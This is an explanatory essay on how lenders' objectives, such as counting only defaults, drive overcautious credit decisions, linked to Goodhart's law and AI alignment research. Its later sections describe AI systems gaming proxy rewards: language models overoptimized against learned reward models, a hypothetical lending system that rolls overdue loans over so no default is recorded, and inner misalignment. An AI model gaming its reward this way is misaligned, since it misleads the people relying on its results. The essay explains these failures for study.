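Model Y has the higher AUC in both cases, but it is better for the business only when defaults are expensive. A team that picks the model with the highest AUC is judging what errors cost without examining those costs. The AUC is still useful for ruling out poor models, because a model that ranks borrowers better at every cut-off is better whatever the errors cost.

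Lenders sometimes read more into these scores than they measure. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi spent nine months studying credit scoring in Nairobi for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026). A product lead at a bank complained to them that scorecards with a Gini of 80 or 85 percent had gone on to produce default rates of 15 to 30 percent. Perhaps the scorecards worked less well on new applicants than on old ones. But even a scorecard that kept its high Gini could have produced those default rates, because they depend on who applies and where the bank sets its approval cutoff.

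The same product lead understood well what the Gini omitted. Between 20 and 30 percent of new borrowers in the mass market would fail to repay, but those who did repay tended to borrow again, and the bank used them to cover the losses on the rest. A bank that reasons this way might want to accept quite a high default rate among first-time borrowers.

### Settings that nobody changes

Machine-learning software often turns a probability into a yes-or-no prediction at 50 percent unless the user changes the setting. An engineer who keeps the default has still chosen a cut-off, one that gives the fewest wrong decisions. That suits a business only if approving a bad loan costs exactly as much as refusing a good one. In mortgage lending, it would lead the lender to approve almost everyone, the same fault that rewarding accuracy produced in the five-band example.

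An engineer who notices that the model hardly ever predicts a default might try a common remedy, duplicating the defaulters' records in the training data until they make up half of it. This can lead the bank to refuse too many applicants. If 2 percent of borrowers default, the duplication multiplies the predicted odds of default by 49, so an applicant whose true default probability is 2 percent gets a prediction of 50 percent. If the cut-off is still 50 percent, the bank will refuse everyone who is riskier than average, including many applicants who would have been profitable.

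The bank has gone from very lax to very strict without anyone discussing what a default costs. An experienced credit team would probably notice this. The danger is greater when a general-purpose data team builds the model and treats the cut-off as part of the software.

### Outcomes that never enter the data

Even a team that gets all of this right can learn only from loans the bank made. Refused applications have no repayment outcome to record, so researchers call the data selectively labeled. A report on the model's past performance therefore includes approved loans that defaulted but can't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

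Retraining on these data can make a mistaken refusal permanent. Suppose self-employed applicants in one town have a true default probability of 5 percent. With the invented amounts used earlier, a loan to one of them earns $5,550 on average, and the bank should refuse only applicants whose default probability is above about 13 percent.

1. The bank's records contain 20 of these borrowers. By bad luck three of them defaulted, so the model estimates a default probability of 15 percent.
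2. Because 15 percent is above the cut-off, the bank refuses all new applicants from the group.
3. Nobody in the group gets a loan, so the bank records no new outcomes for them.
4. A year later the bank retrains the model. The only evidence about the group is the same 20 loans, and the estimate is still 15 percent.

If the true default rate is 5 percent, three or more of 20 borrowers will default by chance about 7.5 percent of the time. A bank that divided its applicants into 40 such groups would wrongly shut out about three of those groups.

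The opposite mistake, underestimating a group's default rate, tends to correct itself. If the model estimates 5 percent for a group whose true rate is 20 percent, the bank keeps lending to the group, more borrowers default than predicted, and the next version of the model gives a higher estimate. Retraining therefore corrects estimates that were too optimistic but leaves the overly pessimistic ones in place. Over the years, more groups can lose access to loans after a chance run of defaults, and the bank gets no evidence that would lead it to lend to them again. Its default rate looks fine throughout. Real models reduce this effect by pooling information from similar borrowers, so they rarely judge a group on 20 loans alone.

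Selective labels can also make a bank too lax. Suppose human underwriters approved applicants with low credit scores only when the applicants had wealthy parents, and nobody recorded this. Most of these borrowers repaid. A model trained on the records would predict that applicants with low scores will usually repay, and a bank that relied on it would start lending to all of them, including those without wealthy parents. Whether retraining makes a bank too cautious or too lax depends on how the bank chose its past borrowers.

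Banks also lack information about many applicants. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that missing data can bias screening decisions, including loan decisions, because uncertainty makes it harder to identify equally qualified people in different groups. A reliable person with one credit card and no past loans looks to a bank much like an unreliable person with the same short history.

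Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) describes research on this problem in mortgages by the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, who used credit records on 50 million people. Credit scores were about 5 percent less accurate at predicting default for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10 percent less accurate for the poorest fifth than for people with higher incomes. Models tuned for these groups did hardly any better, which suggests that the inaccuracy came from the data. Fuller credit files could close about half the gap. People who can't get a mortgage also lose a chance to build a credit history, which helps keep their files thin.

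### Finding out about refused applicants

The cheapest way for the bank to fill the gap is to fit a model to its approved loans, use it to predict whether the refused applicants would have defaulted, and then train on both groups as if the predictions were facts. This can't correct a mistake about the refused applicants unless the bank brings in information from elsewhere. In the example of the self-employed, it would add the refused applicants to the training data with a predicted default rate of 15 percent.

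Dobbie and colleagues make an assumption of this sort when they estimate that the British lender could gain £55 per applicant, or 21 percent, from an algorithm that predicts long-run profit. They had to fill in profits for everyone who never took a loan, and they assumed that the algorithm would have predicted those profits perfectly. The estimate is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast.

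Blattner and Nelson used outside information about how rejected mortgage applicants had kept up with other debts, such as car loans. According to Stanford HAI, repayment of those debts correlates very closely with mortgage default. Using this information is much better than using a model to check itself, but a car loan is smaller and shorter than a mortgage, and whether a homeowner in trouble defaults depends partly on house prices. The method is also least informative about people with no other loans, who often have the thinnest credit files.

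Another approach avoids guessing by comparing lenient and strict decision-makers. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used it to compare an algorithm with bail judges, who face the same problem because they never learn whether a defendant they kept in jail would have returned for trial. In lending, suppose a lenient examiner approves 80 of every 100 applicants, a strict one approves 70, and the firm assigns applicants to them at random. Researchers take the lenient examiner's 80 borrowers, whose outcomes they know, and have the algorithm refuse ten of them. They can then compare the remaining 70 with the strict examiner's 70, using real outcomes for both.

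Dobbie and colleagues applied this method to the British lender. They sorted the examiners into fifths by leniency and compared the most lenient fifth with the next. Examiners in the second fifth refused 8.5 percentage points more of their applicants. This reduced the default rate by 2.3 points but also reduced long-run profit by £29 per applicant. An algorithm that refused the same number of extra people, lowest predicted profit first, would have raised profit by £38 per applicant. Across the whole range of examiners, greater strictness cost the firm more than refusing applicants at random would have.

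The paper concludes that examiners acted almost as if they were minimizing early defaults. That slightly overstates their performance, because an algorithm minimizing early defaults would have cut the default rate by 4.8 points, about twice as much as the examiners did. But they were clearly better at avoiding defaults than at finding profitable customers, as one would expect from their bonus.

This method can test only rules that are stricter than the most lenient examiner. Nobody has outcomes for the people whom every examiner refuses, and those may include the good borrowers a cautious lender most needs to find. The method also requires examiners who disagree, and they disagree less when most lenders follow recommendations from the same program, such as Desktop Underwriter. Researchers can sometimes use a change in the program's rules instead of disagreement between examiners, as with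 the FHA's rule change in 2016.

The most direct solution is for the bank to approve some applicants it would normally refuse. "If you're a bank, you could give loans to people and see who pays," Blattner told Stanford HAI, adding that some financial technology companies already do this.

How much a lender loses when its model favors the wrong borrowers depends on the size of the loans. One Nairobi start-up that Mwesigwa and colleagues studied began with loans of 500 Kenyan shillings, about $4. Its first model favored people with a lot of money passing through their accounts, and only about 20 percent of the loans were repaid. The start-up learned that these people weren't much bothered by small penalties and paid when they felt like it. Someone at the firm recalled that the result "wasn't the end of the world", since they were only running experiments. If a thousand such borrowers had all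 defaulted, the start-up would have lost about $4,000.

A mortgage experiment costs far more. Suppose the bank in the invented example lends to 200 applicants picked at random from a group it believes has a 20 percent chance of default. If the bank is right, the loans will lose $960,000 on average. If the true figure is 8 percent, they will earn about $696,000, and the bank will have found profitable customers it used to turn away. The measured default rate would usually be within five or six percentage points of the true one, close enough to tell the two cases apart most of the time.

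The bank would have to wait years for the answer, though, and house prices could change in the meantime. Some borrowers would also lose their homes because of an experiment. The bank could reduce the risk by asking for larger down payments, but people with more of their own money in a house are less likely to default, so the results would apply less well to ordinary loans.

### Audits that target a known conflict

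A regulator or a bank's own board may want to check what objective a finished model serves, which is difficult when the model combines hundreds of variables. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyzes the problem as a conflict between a lender that builds a model to suit itself and a regulator that wants something slightly different. The lender might maximize profit, while the regulator also cares about how the loans would perform in a recession. The regulator can't take in the whole model, so it has to rely on a simple description, such as how strongly the scores depend on a few variables.

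One solution is to allow only models simple enough for the regulator to understand fully. The economists show that this is usually wasteful, because simple models predict less well, and that it makes sense only if the two sides disagree a great deal or little is lost by keeping the model simple. Otherwise the regulator does better to allow complex models whose descriptions look acceptable. The choice of variables for the description then matters. Standard tools pick those that best summarize the model's average behavior, while a targeted audit picks those most closely connected to the conflict, such as the ones that differ most between minority and non-minority applicants.

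The economists tested these policies on data from a large credit bureau. They acted as a lender making unsecured consumer loans and built a credit score from more than 500 variables, using records of over 200,000 borrowers. One of their hypothetical regulators wanted similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants.

| What the regulator requires | How much likelier the lender is to approve non-minority applicants |
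|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 percentage points |
| A simple, fully transparent model | 3.5 points |
| A complex model with a general-purpose description | 0.9 points |
| A complex model with a targeted description | Close to zero |

The simple model reduced the gap least and predicted default considerably worse. The score still predicted default well with the targeted description. Targeting also gave the best results for a second imagined regulator, who wanted the score to remain reliable in a bad economy.

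These are simulations, and a real lender might look for ways to satisfy the description while keeping the model it preferred. The regulators in the exercise also knew from the start what they disagreed with the lender about. Blattner and colleagues mention that an audit could also target a conflict over an excess of one kind of error, and excessive caution in mortgage lending would be an example. An auditor could examine the variables that separate applicants just above the cut-off from those just below it. But to tell whether the lender was refusing good loans, the auditor would need to know how some of the refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender's own records don't show.

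## The mortgage case and the general problem of proxy objectives

Management writers, economists and AI researchers have all described failures that resemble a lender turning away profitable customers because someone counts only its bad loans. They disagree about the cause, and the remedy depends on it.

### Rewarding one result and hoping for another

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes organizations that reward one kind of behavior while hoping for another. Its medical example closely resembles the lender's problem. A doctor can make the mistake of telling a healthy person they are sick or a sick person they are well. Missing an illness can bring guilt, embarrassment and a malpractice suit, whereas treating a healthy person brings in fees from a patient who is unlikely to die suddenly. Kerr thinks doctors therefore accept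 many false alarms to avoid missing an illness. Bank managers have a similar incentive, because the accounts show defaults but not the good loans that were refused.

Counting only visible errors can also make an organization too generous. Kerr describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones often kept quiet, so new employees soon learned "When in doubt, pay it out!" A lender hears much less about its wrongful refusals, because rejected applicants can't prove they would have repaid.

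Kerr relies mostly on anecdotes like these, but he gives figures for Broward County, Florida, where psychiatrists received $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of 598 cases in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees may have caused the high rate, or people may have brought cases mainly when the incapacity was obvious.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organizations often have to serve conflicting goals, so a reward that looks inconsistent may be deliberate. A bank might pay its sales staff for volume and its risk staff for low defaults, and expect the arguments between them to produce sensible lending. The risk team's one-sided target does little harm under that arrangement, but it does more if the bank automates its decisions with a cut-off that the risk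 team chose to meet its own target, because nobody then argues for the refused applicants.

In the same year as Kerr's original article, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when someone tries to use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this observation. Most people know Goodhart's law as the shorter claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart was describing a measure that worked until someone tried to use it for control, whereas Kerr's organizations rewarded the wrong thing from the start.

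*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains mathematically how a reward for one task can harm performance on another. A principal, such as an employer, pays an agent, such as an employee, to do several tasks. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, written t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t), and the principal receives a benefit B(t). The principal sees only imperfect measurements of the effort and pays a wage that depends on them.

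For their main results, the economists assume that C depends only on total effort. An hour of work is then equally burdensome on any task, so the agent spends it where it adds most to the wage. If the employer raises the reward for a measured task, the agent spends less time on tasks that nobody can measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it for the agent's time, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. An employer can also divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

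An underwriter who earns a bonus only for avoiding defaults has little reason to spend time on a self-employed applicant with untidy records, even though that applicant may well be a good borrower. The theory fits software less well, because a model doesn't have limited hours to allocate. Dividing the work doesn't solve the problem of where to set the cut-off either, because refusing an applicant both avoids a possible default and gives up a possible repaid loan.

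### What happens to a goal that the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the principal-agent idea to an AI system whose objective leaves out some of what its designer wants. In its model, the world has L attributes, and the designer's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, prevents all the attributes from rising together, much as a fixed budget would. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the system a proxy objective that rises with only J of the attributes (J < L), and the system changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

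Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is short:

1. Suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum.
2. Lowering it a little relaxes the constraint and leaves the proxy unchanged.
3. The system can then raise one of the attributes that the proxy counts, which increases the proxy.
4. The process therefore hadn't settled.

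The designer may not mind if the omitted attributes matter little. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the designer is certain to lose. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included. The conditions typically hold because of diminishing returns, where each further gain in the proxy is worth less and requires giving up more.

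Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 for each. Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and about 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero, the total rises to 20 as resources shift toward those two, then drops to about 14.1.

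For a lender, the two attributes could be bad loans avoided and good loans made. If the objective counts only bad loans avoided, the first theorem implies that the number of good loans falls to zero, as it does when the bank approves no one.

Some of the assumptions fit a lender well. A lender wants more of both attributes but can't have both in full, because refusing applicants to avoid defaults also means refusing some who would repay. Only a bank that could foresee every default would escape this trade-off. In the example with 1,000 invented applicants, such a bank would refuse the 44 who default and approve everyone else. For an ordinary bank, the trade-off worsens as lending gets stricter, because avoiding each additional default means refusing more applicants who would repay.

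Profit in that example rises and then falls, much like the website's total. Refusing band E raises profit, and then refusing each safer band lowers it until it reaches zero. A manager who saw only the first step would conclude that fewer bad loans mean more profit.

Other assumptions fit the mortgage case less well. Managers rarely push the proxy to its limit, since a bank that makes no loans soon goes out of business. The number of good loans can't fall below zero, so the bank in the example can lose all its profit but can't suffer the unlimited harm described in the second theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that designers can't list everything they care about, but a bank that has left repaid loans out of its objective can add them.

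"Consequences of Misaligned AI" analyzes two remedies, and a lender could use both. The first is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes. A bank could tell its analysts to reduce defaults without reducing the number of approvals. They would then have to replace each bad loan they avoided with a good one, which they could do only by ranking applicants better. This remedy is much easier to apply when a bank knows the one attribute it omitted than when a system might affect thousands of things nobody has listed.

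The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy so that it includes the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is the utility gained per unit of the constraint that an attribute uses up, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ). Small improvements in such a proxy also improve the designer's utility, provided the system doesn't waste resources. Reducing defaults is a good target while a bank approves everyone but a poor one once it refuses bands D and E, so someone has to notice when the target needs to change.

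### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant proposed in 2018 that Goodhart's law covers four kinds of failure, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes all four, and each can occur in lending.

Regressional failure happens because a measure contains noise. Some applicants look safe because they are safe, and others because of luck or missing information, so a bank that picks the applicants who look safest also picks the luckiest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If true quality X and noise Z are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, then the expected quality of someone with measured score m is:

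average of X + (m − average of X) × Var(X) ÷ (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and noise vary equally, an applicant who scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better. *Embedded Agency* treats this as probably the easiest of the four to correct, since a statistician can allow for the noise. A calibrated default model already makes this correction. The effect can return when a team tests dozens of models on the same past loans and keeps the one that scores best, because its score is partly luck. But under the formula a higher score always means higher expected quality, so this kind of noise can't explain why profit falls as the bank gets stricter.

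An extremal failure occurs when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which it moved together with the goal. Suppose a bank's default rate has always been between 3 and 5 percent, and profit was higher in the years with fewer defaults. The managers then set a target of half a percent. In the five-band example, such a target cuts profit by almost half.

Causal failure happens when someone changes a measure that doesn't cause the result they want. A bank might notice that borrowers who took an optional class on home ownership rarely default, and make the class compulsory. If those borrowers rarely defaulted only because careful people were more likely to sign up, the default rate won't change.

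Adversarial failure requires someone who benefits from defeating the measure, such as a broker who overstates an applicant's income to get a loan approved. It can happen without anyone lying, because a lender that knows which facts a buyer of its loans will check can ignore the others.

### Default models that failed after lenders changed

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied what happened when lenders did stop caring. Their data covered American subprime mortgages (home loans to riskier borrowers) made between 1997 and 2006. Through securitization, lenders pooled these loans and sold them to investors as securities. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized grew from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006.

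Economists distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information that a lender can't prove to anyone else. A loan officer might suspect after an interview that an applicant is about to lose their job, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to spend time looking into such suspicions, but a lender that sells its loans has much less reason to, because investors will pay only for what they can verify.

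Changes in interest rates fit this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the house's price) explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with similar scores also narrowed, by about 6.8 percent a year for scores below 600 and 2.5 percent for higher ones. Lenders seem to have increasingly treated borrowers with the same score alike, especially when the score was low and further questions would have been most useful.

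To test default models, the economists fitted one to loans made between 1997 and 2000, using hard information and the loan terms to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. They then applied it to later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and small down payments. From 2003 they were also larger for loans with little documentation of income or assets, where soft information matters most.

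Falling house prices, the obvious rival explanation, can't account for the errors on loans made up to 2004, because national prices hadn't fallen by the time those loans were two years old. For later loans, the economists refitted the model each year and gave it the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, information no forecaster could have had when the loan was made.

| Year of loan | Error of the 1997–2000 model | Error after yearly refitting | Error with later house prices added |
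|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

Each error is the actual default rate minus the predicted rate. House prices explain a large part of the failure, but roughly half of the refitted model's error remains. The economists also used loans from earlier years to predict defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still limited. The average error was close to zero.

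Another possible explanation was that borrowers had learned to raise their own credit scores artificially. An artificially raised score should drop soon after the borrower gets the loan. In a separate set of subprime loans, drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, the opposite of what this explanation requires.

The published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), states more bluntly that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported, even when other facts suggested a worse borrower. At one time, a loan officer had also questioned and accepted most borrowers with a credit score of 600. Later, anyone with that score might get a loan. The model's formula stayed the same while the group of borrowers it described got worse.

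Economists call this a Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned that statistical relationships can break down when a change in conditions leads people to behave differently. It is also a clear case of Goodhart's law, because selling loans based on a few reported numbers made those numbers less informative.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, cast doubt on how much of the trouble came from securitization. They examined millions of mortgages of many kinds made between 2004 and 2016. Default models, including newer machine-learning ones, often predicted badly for loans made in years outside their training data. This was true even after 2008, when the kind of securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost vanished. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the problem to changes over time in how the facts on an application relate to later events that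 trigger default. Training on loans from both good and bad years generally made the traditional models more stable but did little for the random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

A default model can therefore fail even if nobody games it or responds to it, so a bad forecast alone isn't evidence of Goodhart's law. The evidence for Rajan and colleagues' explanation is where the errors were largest and how interest rates changed. A general shift in the economy doesn't easily explain either. Lenders' behavior probably caused part of the failure, but how much is uncertain.

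The subprime lenders approved too many bad loans because the numbers they reported had become poor predictors. The overcautious bank in the running example makes the opposite mistake, refusing too many good loans even when its predictions are accurate.

### Learned rewards that stop tracking the real goal

AI researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Developers often train them with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, studied the effects of overoptimization, their term for optimizing too heavily for these scores.

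Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model as a substitute for human judgment. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. In one method, best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed a simple curve:

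R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original language model would produce, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and returns to its starting value at d = α ÷ β. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself in response to the scores, gave a slightly different curve with the same rise and fall.

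These experiments used GPT-3-family models, so the numbers come from an early generation. The curve still resembles the bank's profit as it refuses more bands, but the causes differ. Larger reward models and more training data improved gold scores by making the proxy a more accurate copy of the gold model. A more accurate default model doesn't help in the same way when a bank penalizes defaults and gives no credit for repaid loans, because refusing everyone still gets the best score.

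The researchers also tried a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In their setup, it worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score for a given distance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) mentions limits on optimization among the proposed responses to misspecified objectives. A bank does something similar when it settles for a moderately low default rate. This limits the damage, but the bank still needs to know roughly where profit peaks.

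The harm from overoptimization depends partly on the proxy's largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how common very large gaps are. When large gaps are common enough, the highest scores go mainly to cases where the measure is badly wrong.

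Judged by outcome, the bank that refuses everyone is an example of the strong form, since its profit ends below where it began. But the decline comes from an accumulation of small losses rather than from rare, extreme errors, because each refusal in bands A to D gives up a little expected profit.

Even a proxy that is almost entirely accurate can keep a system that acts over time from reaching the true goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a reward that mostly reflects the true goal but also slightly rewards a useful step towards it. The system can get the most reward by staying at that step forever, because reaching the goal brings one large reward, after which the system must go through a long stretch with little reward.

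A bank could make the same mistake with its capital. Suppose a lending system earns 15 points for a repaid loan and one point for each month in which its money is safe and ready to lend. If each loan ties up the money for 30 months, lending earns half a point a month, while holding the money earns a full point. The system therefore never lends, even though a repaid loan earns fifteen times as many points as a safe month. Rewarding repaid loans isn't always enough, because the reward also has to be large enough relative to the reward for holding the money.

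### Which fault the lender has

People often use "misalignment" for four problems that need different fixes. AI researchers have specific names for two of them. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole in how the reward is defined or measured. Inner misalignment means that a trained system has learned to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded, usually because both goals led to the same behavior during training.

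| Fault | Example in lending | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete objective | The score penalizes defaults and gives nothing for repaid loans | Adding what is missing, in the right proportion |
| Proxy that breaks under pressure | Credit scores predict default less well once lenders stop checking anything else | New measures, or less reliance on the old ones |
| Reward hacking | A system keeps rolling overdue loans into new ones so that nobody records a default | Closing the loophole |
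| Inner misalignment | A system trained on profit while house prices were rising learns to seek large loans, and still does when they lose money | Changing the training, since the objective was already right |

The overcautious mortgage lender has an incomplete objective. Its count of bad loans stays accurate however hard the managers try to reduce it, so a count of zero means the bank has no bad loans. The lender makes the decisions the objective rewards, and nobody has exploited a loophole. If the bank switched the objective to profit and kept the same model, data and applicants, it would approve bands A to D, but that change alone wouldn't fix the other three faults.

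Inner misalignment hardly applies to an ordinary default model, which can misjudge a borrower's risk but only estimates a probability and has no goal of its own. A system that chooses loans and learns from the results could develop inner misalignment, and its designers couldn't rule that out just by checking the reward.

A real lender's objective can have several faults at once. A target for early defaults leaves out repaid loans and encourages reward hacking by anyone who can delay a default until after the lender counts defaults. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need had a different weakness, because its label was a poor measure of need even before anyone optimized for it.

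There is a good case for calling the lender's fault misspecification rather than an alignment failure. The bank knows what it wants, can express most of it in dollars, and can change the cut-off in an afternoon. The software doesn't resist the change or behave differently when someone inspects it. A clerk working by hand with the same target would refuse the same people, and Kerr described the doctors' version of the problem without mentioning computers. Calling this an AI alignment failure could also lead a bank to look for a technical problem when its managers have chosen a bad target.

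The mortgage case is best described as a failure of outer alignment, because the objective doesn't match what the bank wants. A bank that has never written its objective down may not notice the mismatch, and the more diligently it pursues that objective, the more it loses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem describes this result quite well.

Both descriptions are correct, but "misspecification" is more useful to the bank because it shows what to fix. The lender's case is an outer alignment failure that is unusually easy to fix, because the designers can name the missing goal and assign it a monetary value. Researchers worry most about systems whose designers can't do that, or whose behavior would still be wrong if they did.

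## Pricing the two kinds of error

A bank whose rule penalizes defaults but gives no credit for repaid loans can correct the rule by putting a dollar amount on each possible result. The bank then approves an applicant when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. The calculation is short, but it requires sensible dollar amounts and reliable default probabilities.

### The break-even rule

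A cost matrix is a table giving the cost or benefit of each decision under each outcome. With the amounts from the example of 1,000 invented applicants, the bank's matrix looks like this:

| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +$9,000 | −$60,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Both entries for a refusal are zero because the bank keeps its money whatever the applicant would have done. Call the gain on a repaid loan G, the loss on a default B, and the applicant's default probability p. The rule follows in three steps:

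1. Approving the applicant has an expected profit of (1 − p)G − pB, and refusing has a profit of zero.
2. Approving is therefore better when (1 − p)G is greater than pB.
3. Rearranged, that means approving when p is less than G ÷ (G + B).

The last expression is the break-even probability, which here is $9,000 ÷ $69,000, or 13.0 percent. The riskiest applicants in bands A to D have a 12 percent chance of default and those in band E have a 30 percent chance, so the bank approves only A to D, which is the most profitable of its six policies. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of B to G, so it would be the same if both amounts doubled. At this ratio, one default cancels the gain on about 6.7 repaid loans.

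Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general method for any decision with two options and two outcomes. He recommends training the model in the ordinary way and applying the costs afterwards. He also points out that if one option is at least as good as the other under every outcome, the best policy never needs the other one. This happens when the matrix leaves out G. Approving a good borrower then earns nothing and approving a bad one loses $60,000, so the best policy under that matrix is to refuse everyone. A manager could spot this in the table before anyone trained a model.

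### The weight behind an existing cut-off

The formula can also be used to find the weight that a cut-off implies. A cut-off of t maximizes profit only if B ÷ G equals (1 − t) ÷ t. The value of (1 − t) ÷ t is the rule's implied weight, the number of good loans refused that it treats as equal to one bad loan approved. The implied weight is 99 for a cut-off of 1 percent and 1 for a cut-off of 50 percent.

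Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that measuring a model by its accuracy amounts to choosing a weight of 1. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two that weren't about health care, accuracy was the most common measure for models that make yes-or-no predictions.

When a bank approves or refuses whole bands, its policy fits a range of cut-offs and so a range of weights.

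| Who gets a loan | Cut-off | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Above 30% | Below 2.3 |
| A to D | 12% to 30% | 2.3 to 7.3 |
| A to C | 6% to 12% | 7.3 to 15.7 |
| A and B | 2% to 6% | 15.7 to 49 |
| A only | 0.5% to 2% | 49 to 199 |
| No one | Below 0.5% | Above 199 |

The true weight is 6.7, so a manager who approves only band A treats each default as at least seven times as bad as it is. To justify that policy, a default would have to cost the lender at least $441,000, more than the entire balance of the average American mortgage in 2025. A loss that large is possible only if something else comes with the default, such as a government penalty. The manager can check whether such a penalty exists.

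Anyone can apply this test to a rule already in use, even if nobody remembers why the rule was chosen. They need the default probabilities of the riskiest applicants it accepts and the safest applicants it refuses.

A target for the average default rate does not imply a fixed weight, because the cut-off that meets it depends on who applies. If the bank had 4,000 applicants in band A instead of 400, it could approve bands A to C with an average default rate of 0.8 percent, and its implied weight would be between 7.3 and 15.7. The same target of under 1 percent can therefore cost one bank very little and another almost half its profit.

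The result also depends on the default rate the lender expected. For borrowers with middling credit scores, the Pew Charitable Trusts reports that the rate rose from 2.4 percent on loans from 2000–2004 to 10.1 percent on loans from 2005–2009. A lender that refused these borrowers while expecting the lower rate had an implied weight of at least 41. If it expected the higher rate, the weight could have been as low as 9, which is close to the invented bank's true ratio. We therefore can't tell from the refusals alone whether a lender gave defaults too much weight or expected many of them.

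Medical researchers use the same exchange rate to judge tests and treatments. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer is above 5 percent accepts up to 19 unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) applies the idea to credit. In lending terms, its measure counts the defaulters a rule catches and subtracts t ÷ (1 − t) for each good borrower the rule turns away.

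### A similar test for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tested reward functions that other researchers had written for self-driving cars. It compared three trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. Staying parked is like refusing a loan, since the car takes no risk and makes no progress.

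"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" first checks whether each reward function scores a parked car higher than one that crashes halfway through its trip. Of the nine reward functions whose scores could be calculated, seven scored the crash higher. This can happen when a function gives points for progress and the points for half a trip exceed the crash penalty.

They then looked for the chance of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

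score for parking = p × (score for success) + (1 − p) × (score for crashing)

Suppose a reward function gives a car 100 points for completing a 10-kilometer trip, −100 for crashing halfway and zero for staying parked. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when the car's probability of completing the trip is one half. It then crashes, on average, once for every trip it completes, or once every 15 kilometers. Driving has a higher expected reward than parking for any car that crashes less often than that.

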